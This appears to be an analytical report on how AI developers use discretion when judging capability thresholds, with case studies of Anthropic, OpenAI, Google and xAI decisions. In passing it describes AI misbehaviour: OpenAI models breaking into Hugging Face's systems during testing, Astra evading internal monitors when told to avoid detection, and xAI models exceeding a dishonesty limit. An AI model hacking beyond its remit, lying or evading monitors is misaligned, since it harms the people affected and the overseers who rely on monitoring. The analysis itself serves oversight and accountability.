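Company accounts also depend on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay or how long a machine will last. A slightly more optimistic estimate can turn a small loss into a small profit. Managers may worry about how investors, lenders and their own boards will react to a loss, even though no regulation requires a company to make a profit.

In 1997, David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev looked for signs that companies manage their earnings to avoid reporting losses, using the annual earnings of thousands of American companies. They divided each company's earnings by its market value to compare large and small firms, then counted how many companies fell into each narrow range. The counts changed smoothly from one range to the next except around zero, where there were too few small losses and too many small profits. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies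 that would otherwise have reported a small loss had managed their earnings to show a profit.

Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued in 2005 that researchers' methods could produce this shortage of small losses. Investors value loss-making companies differently from profitable ones. If a company with a small loss has a lower market value than one with an equally small profit, dividing earnings by market value moves the loss further from zero and leaves a gap just below zero. Requiring a share price for every company can also remove more small losses than small profits from the sample. When Durtschi and Easton used plain earnings per share, the shortage disappeared.

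Taxes and one-off costs could also contribute. William Beaver, Maureen McNichols and Karen Nelson pointed out in 2007 that income tax pulls profitable companies' earnings down towards zero, while large one-off costs often push loss-making companies' earnings further below zero.

Burgstahler and Elizabeth Chuk replied in 2015 that scaling and sample selection do not explain the gap, and that tests on unscaled earnings can hide it by mixing companies of very different sizes. In the same year, Thomas Gilliam, Frank Heflin and Jeffrey Paterson found that the gap disappeared after 2002, when Congress tightened the law on company accounts through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. If the gap came only from dividing by market value, it should have survived the new law. Some of the original pattern was therefore probably real, but its size depends on the method used, and the estimate of 30% to 44% deserves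 caution.

Even a real gap doesn't show which companies caused it. Some companies do earn a very small profit, and their accounts may look just like those of a company that adjusted an estimate to report one.

### Telling exploited discretion from honest error

These studies point to three patterns that can appear in a firm's results when it exploits its discretion. Finding them does not require evidence of intent, but each can also have an innocent cause.

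| Mark | Example | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Errors lean one way | German banks predicted fewer defaults than occurred | The most optimistic bank wins the loan |
| Errors grow with the cost of compliance | Banks had more excess losses after their capital fell | A crisis weakens both the bank and its model |
| Results cluster beside the limit | Companies reported too many small profits and too few small losses | The method of measurement creates the gap |

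Researchers could detect these marks because they had many observations and could usually check them against later outcomes. The safest quarter of German loans made up about 60,000 yearly records. The banks' estimates implied roughly 36 defaults among them, but there were about 315. A supervisor looking at only one of those loans could have learned almost nothing, because a company with a 0.06% chance of default does occasionally default.

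Supervisors had much of this evidence and still did not stop the underestimation. Behn and colleagues note that supervisors had hundreds of models to assess and took them one at a time, which left fewer loans to judge each model by. They also did not see the interest rates on individual loans. The pattern became clear only when researchers combined the records of many banks over five years.

Comparing several firms' estimates of the same thing can partly substitute for checking each estimate against later outcomes, as Plosser and Santos showed with loans that banks had made jointly. To make a similar comparison for an AI model, outsiders would need independent estimates of its capabilities.

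## Where a capability threshold leaves room for judgment

To decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, an AI developer's staff must interpret the threshold, choose tests, draw a conclusion from the results and decide how sure they need to be. If they conclude that the model is over the threshold, they must judge whether the safeguards are strong enough. The company can also rewrite the rules. It has no published formula to apply, and it seldom gets a clear answer afterwards about whether it was right. A bank, by contrast, puts its risk estimate into a published formula, and loan defaults later show how accurate the estimate was.

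In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide whether a model they had just trained could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

### What the words require

A company judging its model starts with the wording of its own threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the newest version on Anthropic's website in early December 2026, has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one for models that help "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

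Neither definition contains a number. Anthropic's concerns what people could do, while Google's concerns expected harm, which also depends on how many people would try. A model that halved the time a biology graduate needs to make a known toxin might therefore meet Anthropic's definition but not Google's.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Staff still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones are "hardened". A critical blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the company's lower cyber threshold "pretty vague".

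Outsiders can't see how a company interprets these published definitions in a close case. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If the officer takes "significantly" to mean a large increase in an amateur's chance of success, and the model provides a moderate one, the company can truthfully report that the model is below the threshold. It would publish the same statement whether the officer chose that interpretation because it was sensible or because it allowed a release.

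In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The companies generally did not set numerical limits on risk or specify the capability level at which they would pause development. The grades cover only the written frameworks, and the criteria reward precision, so a company that acts carefully but has a loosely worded framework would score badly.

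xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did adopt a numerical limit. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons before release. Outsiders with the same questions could check the result, much as supervisors count a bank's excess losses. They could also work out how often luck would hide a breach. A model that really answers 7% of such questions would pass a 100-question test about 16% of the time, but it would pass a 1,000-question test less than 1% of the time. However, xAI still chose the questions. A low answer rate also shows only that the model usually refuses, and a determined user might find a way round the refusals.

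### Choosing the tests

A company cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon to find out whether its model helps, so it has to use proxy evaluations, which test related abilities that it can measure. It might quiz the model on virology, or compare how well novices carry out harmless laboratory work with and without the model's help.

Test results depend on how hard the testers try to get the model to succeed. If a model solves a difficult problem in one attempt out of five, and testers allow ten independent attempts, it will succeed at least once 89% of the time. Testers can also give it software tools or more computing time. Google says it seeks to apply "appropriate" aids, which leaves staff to decide what real attackers would use. A company that tries too little will underestimate its model, whether from inexperience or because it would prefer a low score.

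In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its own evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts or letting it reason step by step. It also said it had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some tasks named in its policy. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Anthropic could recognise a three-day delay as a lapse because its first policy had set a three-month interval between tests. The next version extended the interval to six months and replaced the specified tests with a general requirement to make a case that a model is far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that the short interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers. These are good reasons, but outsiders can no longer catch the company using the wrong test, because the policy doesn't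 specify which tests to run.

Google uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn staff that a model may reach the real threshold before its next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how dangerous the model is. If they decide that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the real threshold, their response "may include updating the alert threshold". A company should move an alert threshold that triggers too early, but if Google moved it every time a model reached it, outsiders might see only a series of models below the real threshold.

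### Drawing a conclusion from mixed evidence

A high score is weak evidence of danger if harmless models also score high. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high.

Suppose staff think there is a 30% chance that a model is over the threshold. They expect a model over the threshold to pass a quick test 95% of the time and a model below it to pass 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises their estimate only to 40%.

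Slower studies can provide better evidence, but they may finish too late. Anthropic supported a large trial in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological materials. The results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

Experts therefore have to fill the gaps with judgment. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a "holistic risk assessment process". In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Partly for that reason, it published a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging its users' or developer's work.

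Company experts who make these judgments know far more than the people making choices in Haisley and Weber's experiment, who interpreted ambiguous odds in their own favour. But the experts also have more to gain from a favourable answer. An outsider who reads that experts considered a model safe cannot tell how much their employer's interests affected their view.

Better access does not always settle the matter. The evaluator METR saw extensive private data when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so the public had to judge the same question with less evidence. Much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations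 were very uncertain about it.

### How sure the company must be

Suppose the staff's final estimate is a 40% chance that the model is over the threshold. If the company acts only when tests show that a model is dangerous, it will treat this one as below the threshold. If it acts whenever it cannot rule out danger, it will treat the model as above the threshold, which is called a precautionary designation.

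Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low. OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity in August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

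A precautionary standard leaves less room for a convenient reading, because doubt no longer counts in favour of release. But no test can reduce the chance of danger to zero, so somebody must decide whether a danger with a remaining chance of 10% or 2% counts as ruled out. OpenAI's announcement gave no figure, and it concerned the kind of decision that outsiders can easily see. When a company decides instead that it *can* rule out a danger, the only public sign may be a sentence in a long technical document.

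A single threshold can mix several standards of proof. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. For the acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" that the rate of progress has doubled. It must be "plausible" that automation explains much of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem "likely" if the trend continues.

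Doubling the rate is demanding. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 each year on Anthropic's measure, they would have to improve by a factor of 81 in one year, which normally takes two. The company must estimate how fast AI would have advanced without automation, measure or forecast how fast it is advancing, and explain the difference. Staff who leaned towards a particular answer could reach it by changing any of these estimates slightly. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

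### Whether the safeguards are good enough

Once a company accepts that a model is over the threshold, it must decide whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to the blog post that criticised the framework, it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

Google recommends a level of security for each threshold, but it can also go ahead with a model if it otherwise judges that "the level of security applied is adequate". It might judge so because the security matches what other companies use for similar models. When Google assesses the risk of misuse, it may also consider whether a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker protections, in which case Google's release might add little danger. But if every developer reasoned this way,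 each could justify its weak safeguards by pointing to the others'.

Anthropic has set a more definite minimum for its protections against biological and chemical weapons. They must include filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Outsiders with access to both sets of filters could compare them. However, filters could meet this standard and still fail to stop a determined attacker. A commenter on a post about the policy estimated that about ten hours' work would defeat the protections on "basically all models", but thought Anthropic might still be meeting its own standard. The commenter admitted to thinking about the subject for only about five hours.

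Even Anthropic's own staff disagreed about whether its security standard required protection against skilled employees who were authorised to handle the model. In May 2025, the month it first applied the standard, Anthropic amended it to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect that danger. The argument is reasonable, but a company that had discovered it could not stop such employees could have made the same change and given the same explanation.

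### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

German banks understated risk most where a slightly lower estimate saved them the most capital. Holden Karnofsky (2026) describes a similar temptation at Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views. He led the rewriting of the company's safety policy.

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards. The policy's higher thresholds included one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop weapons and one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. People generally understood that a company with such a model would have to protect it from government-backed hackers.

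Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching both thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that level of protection in time unless the company paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its models severely enough to have a similar effect. Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company". He also thought it would do the public little good, because competitors would carry on and the evidence of danger would be too weak to persuade governments to act.

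Karnofsky recalls an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the dangerous capabilities and that its safeguards would be strong enough. He does not think the company has "actually made unreasonable calls", but he says he wished it were not in that position.

His account deserves weight because companies rarely volunteer that commercial pressure affects their safety assessments. But he was defending a new policy that removed much of that pressure, so he had a reason to emphasise it. His denial is harder to assess because people may be sincere when they read ambiguous results in their own favour.

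Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to introduce safeguards as a precaution suggests that it did not always choose the less demanding interpretation of a threshold. But it later said that it had been able to introduce them at "reasonable costs", so the decision shows only how the company handled doubt when caution was not too burdensome. Anthropic replaced the policy before it had to act on the same kind of doubt at the thresholds that could have required a long pause.

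### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought every leading developer should do. GovAI explains that the company had previously presented some of the second group as its own commitments, including security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing its models. Anthropic changed these to "industry-wide recommendations" and dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

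The pause had always come with an exception. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to include cases where another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the pause to be binding.

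Anthropic did not weaken the protections it already had. It also promised regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the reports, Anthropic explains how dangerous it considers its models and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments".

In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own and it lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' safety, delaying if necessary, when it has "strong evidence" that all those with such models can make a strong case for their safety. Anthropic concedes that it will often not have enough information to tell whether either condition applies. A developer that wanted to continue could easily, and perhaps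 honestly, conclude that the evidence about its rivals was too weak to require a delay.

Under the new policy, admitting that a model is dangerous has less severe consequences for Anthropic. At the threshold for automated AI research, for example, the company plans ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but no automatic pause. Karnofsky expects the milder consequences to make it easier for the company to be honest in its Risk Reports. A threshold then becomes a more useful measure of risk, though it restrains the company less.

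GovAI's researchers accepted this exchange with reservations. At first they disliked the change, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable after comparing it with two alternatives: Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind its competitors, or kept the promise and used the exception. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. But the researchers noted that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress under the new policy. They also worried that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more about their risks.

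### A promise its author can rewrite

In Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps govern the company. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes. Outsiders can therefore follow this kind of discretion more easily than the choice of tests or the reading of results. The threshold for automated AI research has changed several times:

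| Version | What counted as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two separate levels: fully automating an entry-level remote researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating the growth of AI systems |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not just the productivity of researchers |
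| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must actually be speeding up, not merely faster than it would be without AI tools |

Anthropic says the April and July changes were meant to clarify a threshold that "has proven difficult to operationalize". The February wording was ambiguous, since doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. But both clarifications ruled out readings under which a model could have reached the threshold sooner. Comparing the old and new wording does not reveal whether a wish to avoid crossing the threshold influenced the changes.

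The main argument for this freedom is that nobody can foresee which rules will make AI safer. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's early ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company concluded that models with this ability did not need them. Karnofsky also worries that rigid rules misdirect effort. He suspects the focus on preventing theft of Anthropic's models may have drawn attention away from many smaller security improvements. When staff consider a rule unreasonable, he argues, they may satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose.

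Critics reply that people rely on a promise because they expect it to be kept even when that is inconvenient. The commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Some had urged the commenter to hold the company to its thresholds. The commenter called the new version "a meaningful breaking of a promise", while acknowledging that the text had always allowed revisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

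Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he rejects the idea that it can change the policy whenever it likes, since he began pushing for the new version a year before it appeared. He also thought it better to revise the policy openly than to wait until a model reached a threshold, because other developers would have concluded from a last-minute change that they could scrap such promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

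Unlike in a case of hidden cheating, everyone could see what Anthropic had done, but observers disagreed about whether its promise had allowed it. In reputation models, one visible departure from a rule exposes a normal type. But a company that promises to follow a rule until it finds a better one can depart from it without proving anything about its type.

Karnofsky also doubts that any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy. If observers were certain of that, a developer could not build a reputation for being willing to pause, and other incentives would have to support its promise. Karnofsky expects the consequences of missing the goals in the new Roadmap to include public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews for staff.

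## Disputed threshold decisions, 2025 to 2026

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each made safety decisions that outsiders could examine in some detail. If developers use their discretion to hide breaches, they would tend to choose the less burdensome reading in doubtful cases. When criticised, they would point to ambiguous wording or expert judgment, since outsiders can seldom disprove either. Where a limit is a number, results would cluster just inside it, much as companies report small profits more often than small losses.

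Honest uncertainty should produce mistakes in both directions, so that companies treat some harmless models as dangerous and some dangerous ones as harmless. Close cases usually are ambiguous, so an honest company would cite ambiguity too, and the excuse alone is weak evidence of dishonesty. The direction of a company's decisions is better evidence, especially when the company had both a less burdensome option and a more burdensome one. Even then, outsiders usually can't tell whether a decision was wrong, because they rarely learn how dangerous the model was.

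### Two standards of proof for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The release's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), describes this as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three tests the company used as warning signs.

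The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not been consistent enough for OpenAI to treat it as High. On the test that OpenAI associates with consistency, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. With three attempts at each of 34 tasks, the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck. An outsider who knew only the designations would not have guessed that the scores were so close.

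Critics accepted the High designation but accused OpenAI of ignoring one of its consequences. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment when it deploys a model rated High in cybersecurity company-wide or in another large-scale internal deployment. Misalignment here means that the model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report required for such a deployment.

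The company argued that it did not yet need those safeguards. It said it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant the requirement to apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The words "in conjunction with" appear in a column of the framework's table that describes risks. The next column, headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", lists the required safeguards and contains no such condition. OpenAI can argue from the heading that each safeguard applies only to the risk described beside it. The critics' reading is simpler, because the requirement makes complete sense without the condition.

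Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises, argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law.

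Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on proxy evaluations, such as a set of command-line tasks, and on its experts' judgment. But the same safety report contains evidence that points toward such autonomy. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, it found the model still making meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Persistence on one task doesn't prove that a model could run an attack unaided, but it makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

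OpenAI therefore applied two standards of proof to the same model. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked autonomy even though it could not properly measure it. The strict standard for hacking triggered safeguards that the company had ready, while the lenient standard for autonomy let it avoid safeguards that it had not finished.

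Of these cases, this one provides the best evidence that cost influenced a decision, because the same company judged the same model at the same time. It resembles the comparison of German banks' estimates for a single borrower, though with one observation instead of thousands. An innocent explanation is that OpenAI worked on misuse first because it thought misuse by customers was the most immediate danger and its monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave. That would be sensible, but the framework did not make the requirement depend on those reasons.

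### The breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

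The breach was a rare event in the history of capability thresholds because it gave outsiders evidence not selected by the developer. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that a model that could do this clearly had long-range autonomy. The evidence undermined any claim that OpenAI's newest models lacked such autonomy, but it revealed little about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with no reported part in the breach.

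The breach also raised the question of whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) put this question to several specialists in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*. Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the definition, and Johnston said a plain reading would support this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

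OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. It was Johnston, rather than OpenAI, who pointed out that the company's rule was vague. A Critical model must be able to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this incident were severe enough.

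On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. It did not explain how the breach had affected that assessment or mention the unreleased model by name. In September it declared another model Critical and called it the first to receive that designation, which implies that neither model it had named in July had received it.

Declining to call them Critical was the less disruptive choice, since the label would have meant a halt. But OpenAI later reported that immediately after the incident it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI therefore accepted some of the disruption the label would have brought, which suggests that avoiding disruption was not its only concern.

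### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Vague wording cannot explain what happened at xAI, which set a numerical limit on lying in addition to its limit on answers about weapons (xAI, 2025). It would release a model only if the model's "dishonesty rate" was below one in two on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The test gives the model a reason to lie, then asks for its belief in a neutral setting and compares the two answers. The limit therefore applied to a model's behavior rather than its capabilities.

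xAI published the limit together with its first safety report on a model, Grok 4, which had a dishonesty rate of 43%. The table shows the results it reported over the next three months.

| Model | Month of report, 2025 | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September | 63% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November | 49% |
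| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November | 46% |

The 71.9% result came six days after the date on the framework. In its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI said the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because the company had designed the model for programming and did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. The framework contains no exception for programming models. xAI also undercut its own excuse in the model card by acknowledging that people could use the model for general conversation, which it gave as its reason for running most of the usual tests.

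Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's monitoring, argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a programming model because such models take actions as well as answer questions. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects to the limit itself, arguing that MASK has "almost nothing to do" with catastrophic misalignment. If so, xAI still broke its own rule, but doing so added little danger.

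Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning first. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) includes this result but does not discuss the limit. The company found that a short instruction to be truthful cut the rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without reasoning, which would still have been over the limit. It stated in one passage that it had adopted such an instruction and in another that the released version had none.

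The 49% result for Grok 4.1 Thinking looks more like cover, since it is just inside the limit. If we treat the 1,000 questions as independent, a model whose true rate was 51% would score below 50% about a quarter of the time. xAI had trained the model to lie less, according to its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). A developer that trains a model only until it passes will tend to get results just inside the limit, without falsifying anything.

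But a single result just under the limit does not make a cluster, and xAI's other results fit the idea badly. A company that cared about appearing to comply would probably not have published scores of 63% and 71.9%. xAI could also have used its truthfulness instruction to bring the 47% result far below the limit. More likely, xAI did not treat its limit as binding, since it released the models even though the precise number made the breach obvious.

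xAI (2025) kept the limit in the framework it wrote in December to comply with California's law. Later scores were lower, but xAI had changed the test. Grok 4.20 scored 27% on a modified version, as reported in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). For the next results, the company stopped counting answers as lies when the model was obviously playing a role. On this basis, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a rate of 0.67%, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 1.90%.

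The change is defensible, because an actor who reads out a false line is not lying. It also means these figures don't show how much more honest the models became. In the report on Grok 4.5, xAI described the result as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", although its December framework had made the limit a condition of release. The model was well within the limit under the new grading, so xAI had no obvious need to weaken the rule for that release.

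### Google's Deep Think update

The complaint against Google concerns whether an updated product counted as a new model. In February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. According to Gallagher, the new version scored 84.6% on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

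Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so its existing evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, a spokesperson added that Google had also run new tests and that these supported the decision to release. The following week, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate safety report on it. Gallagher infers that the Deep Think update had been running on this newer model all along, and that customers had used it for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

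The inference is plausible but unproven. A model can score much higher on puzzles when it runs for longer on each one, so a large gain doesn't show that Google had replaced the underlying model. If Google ran further evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise to test but failed to publish the results. Gallagher's account also comes from the side that made the complaint. The case fits the prediction that a company will choose the less demanding interpretation, but it is the weakest of the cases against the developers.

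### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Other decisions were precautionary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard it had never used before, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for them. These protections included stronger security against theft and filters to stop people from using the model to make biological or chemical weapons.

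Anthropic could have avoided adding the new protections by saying, truthfully, that its tests had not shown the model to be over the threshold, and few outsiders could have challenged it. Instead it paid for the protections and accepted the annoyance of customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked. The precaution may have been unnecessary, and the company's later laboratory trial did not settle whether it was.

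The decision is good evidence that developers don't always take the least burdensome option. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if caution required a long pause, because by the company's own account the burden in this case was reasonable.

OpenAI also leaned towards caution on biology. Two months after Anthropic, it released ChatGPT Agent, its first system with safeguards for High biological capability, and it was still applying those safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex. When rivals adopt similar protections, each loses fewer customers by having them, but Anthropic did not have that reassurance when it went first.

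### Astra: from doubt to release

OpenAI took the most expensive precaution. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical in cybersecurity. Its staff had reached that conclusion the day before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical after expert tests in which the model found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

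Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after it had announced its doubt. It limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities and added monitoring that could stop suspicious activity. By then it had also interrupted its own work in several ways, starting after the July breach and before it announced its doubt about Astra:

- It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.
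- It held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.
- It suspended many other tasks involving Astra until they met stricter security requirements.
- It began monitoring all use of Astra with software tools. It estimated that monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of the work being monitored.

OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risk.

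The decision counts against the idea that companies use every doubt in their own favour. However, OpenAI announced it only weeks after the Hugging Face breach, when critics were already asking why its other models were not Critical. Another statement that the evidence was inconclusive would have met far more suspicion than usual. The Trump administration was also developing a process for evaluating models before release. A company would therefore have had reason to be cautious whether it wanted to protect people or feared exposure.

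OpenAI also kept some discretion after the designation, because it still had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. It concluded that they were, although its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers instructed the model to avoid detection, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI regarded monitoring as a second line of defence and reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Outsiders had to take much of OpenAI's judgment about its safeguards on trust, as they do when a company decides that a model is below a threshold.

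### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. It did not halt development in the ordinary sense of the words. Smaller-scale training continued while the largest run was on hold, and some training and testing of Astra went ahead because it already met the new security requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies".

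OpenAI could still make a respectable case that it had kept its promise. Its framework requires a halt only until it has *specified* the standards, which could mean writing them down, not putting them into practice. OpenAI listed stricter controls on the day it announced its doubt about Astra, so it might argue that the need for a halt ended almost immediately. But on 18 August it wrote that it had spent the previous weeks defining its stronger requirements and starting to implement them. It did not say in its August and September announcements when it considered the Critical standard complete.

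The answer also depends on when the promise took effect. If it applied only after a confirmed designation, OpenAI did not have to halt in August, and its pauses went further than the framework required. If it applied as soon as OpenAI could not rule out the danger, the training that continued is harder to defend. OpenAI's emphasis on precaution favours the earlier date, but the framework refers to models that have reached the threshold.

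It is also unclear how far the threshold caused the pauses. According to its September account, OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident so that it could strengthen its research systems. A company with no safety framework might have done the same after such an embarrassment. The Astra-specific controls are easier to trace to the threshold, since OpenAI introduced them when it concluded that the model might be Critical.

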